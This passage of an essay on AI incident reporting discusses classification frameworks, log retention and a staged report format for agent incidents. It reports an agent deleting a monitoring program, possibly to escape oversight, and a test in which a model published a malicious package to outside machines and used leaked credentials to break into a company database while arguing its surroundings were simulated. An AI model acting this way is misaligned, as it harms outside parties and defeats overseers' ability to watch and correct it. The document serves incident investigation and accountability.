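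The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common format with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Neither error nor intent affects whether the event qualifies. A separate category, the hazard, covers events that could plausibly have led to harm, and the overnight deletion might belong there. The European Commission (2025) wants its own reporting to match this framework where possible.

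The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both rely on news coverage, so they can record a developer's first label along with the facts. Someone who coded Anthropic's break-ins from the July coverage would probably have recorded a fault in the test setup and then had to revisit the entry in September. METR's scales for overreach and deception partly avoid this problem because they grade what an agent did, but METR also depends on what companies disclose.

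### Sorting causes without choosing a culprit

A database could record several causes for each incident instead of a single verdict. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to do this. It lists system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and divides the cognitive errors by the step at which the agent went wrong. The overnight deletion could be classified under any of these steps.

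| Step | What the overnight agent might have done |
|---|---|
| Observation | Never noticed the line explaining what the program was for |
| Understanding | Read the line but decided that the program was left over from an old test |
| Decision-making | Understood the line and put speed first |
| Action | Meant to delete a temporary file and deleted the monitor |

The word "error" is misleading here. Ezell and colleagues also use it for an agent that pursues an undesirable task, such as manipulating a user into buying a product. An agent that deleted the monitor to escape oversight would therefore have made a "cognitive error" in decision-making, even though it knowingly broke a rule. A report that uses this framework should name the step where the error occurred, or readers will think the developer has found an innocent mistake.

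Investigators need different records for each step. To see whether the agent overlooked the line, they need everything it received, including any text that the scaffolding cut out. To see how it understood the line, they need its written reasoning, despite the limits of that evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep:

- the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and other models, with timestamps
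- a log of changes to the model's training and to the code around it
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, with any errors
- a record of how the agent got access to each tool, for instance with a user's password.

They would keep the logs longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks, even if nothing has gone wrong. They also note that some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data, which can make a full investigation impossible.

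The EU code's five-year retention rule only partly solves this problem. It covers information that a company has gathered about an incident, so it doesn't protect logs that are deleted before anyone notices the incident. In August, Anthropic found its fourth break-in, about seven months after it happened. If Anthropic had kept its test transcripts for only 30 days, the evidence would have been gone.

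### A staged report entry

A developer could combine these ideas in an entry that separates what happened from why, and update it as evidence comes in. As an illustration, the table shows Anthropic's July label for the Claude Mythos 5 incident rewritten in this form. Anthropic did not write this version, and the confidence levels are only suggestions.

| Field | First entry, 30 July 2026 | Update, 9 September 2026 |
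|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Unchanged |
| Setup fault | The test had internet access, although the instructions denied it, and set no limits on where to look | Unchanged |
| Evidence on what the model registered | Wrote that this would be an attack on the real internet, then argued that its surroundings were simulated | In reruns, signs of a real system made it voice more suspicion but attack just as often; a flat statement that the target was real stopped the original upload |
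| Label | Undetermined: mistake, recklessness or knowing violation | Reckless; knowing violation not ruled out |
| Confidence | High for conduct and setup; low for the model's state of mind | High for conduct and setup; moderate for recklessness, since the reruns start from one episode |
| What would change the label | Towards mistake: it stops when it sees signs of a real system. Towards recklessness or worse: it sees them and continues | To knowing violation: strong evidence that it thought the target was probably real while calling it simulated |
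| Next update due | 27 August | 7 October |

The first column uses only facts from Anthropic's July report, so it would not have delayed publication. It also specifies in advance an experiment that could settle the matter and what each result would mean. A developer that has committed to this will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

The confidence field should also record what the investigators could examine, because this limits how sure they can be, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue. But good access isn't enough for high confidence. In July, Anthropic had access to its own model but hadn't yet run the experiments.

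### The trouble with "undetermined"

A developer could write "undetermined" in the first entry and never update it. The word sounds careful, attracts less attention than "knowing violation", and needs no expensive experiments to support it. Developers have a commercial interest in their labels, so some would probably settle for it. A staged entry would then be worse than a wrong label, which outsiders could at least dispute.

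The present rules would do little to prevent this. California doesn't require an amended report. The EU code requires a root cause analysis, but only after the incident is "resolved", which depends on the company taking corrective measures. A company could keep an incident open for months and file updates that contain little detail. It could also repair the network, declare the incident resolved, and write very little about the model in its analysis.

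One remedy would be to set a time limit on "undetermined". By the deadline, perhaps six months after the first entry, the developer would have to publish a finding or explain which of the listed experiments it had run, what they showed, and why the question was still open. Until then, it would have to keep the logs and a working copy of the model. It would also have to maintain precautions suited to the worst explanation that the evidence had not ruled out, which would give it a reason to settle the question.

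That burden could tempt a developer to write "mistake" instead, so "mistake" would need the same kind of support. In the Mythos 5 entry, the developer could write "mistake" only if the model had stopped when it saw signs of a real system. For the most serious incidents, an outside investigator should check that the developer chose experiments that could have produced results unfavourable to the developer. Forensic work is too slow to require this for every alarm.

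Even so, a deadline should not force anyone to reach a verdict the evidence doesn't support. Some logs will be missing, and some models may have no definite belief to find. Aviation investigators who can't finish within a year must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. They can leave a motive undetermined and still report what they ruled out, as the NTSB did for EgyptAir 990.
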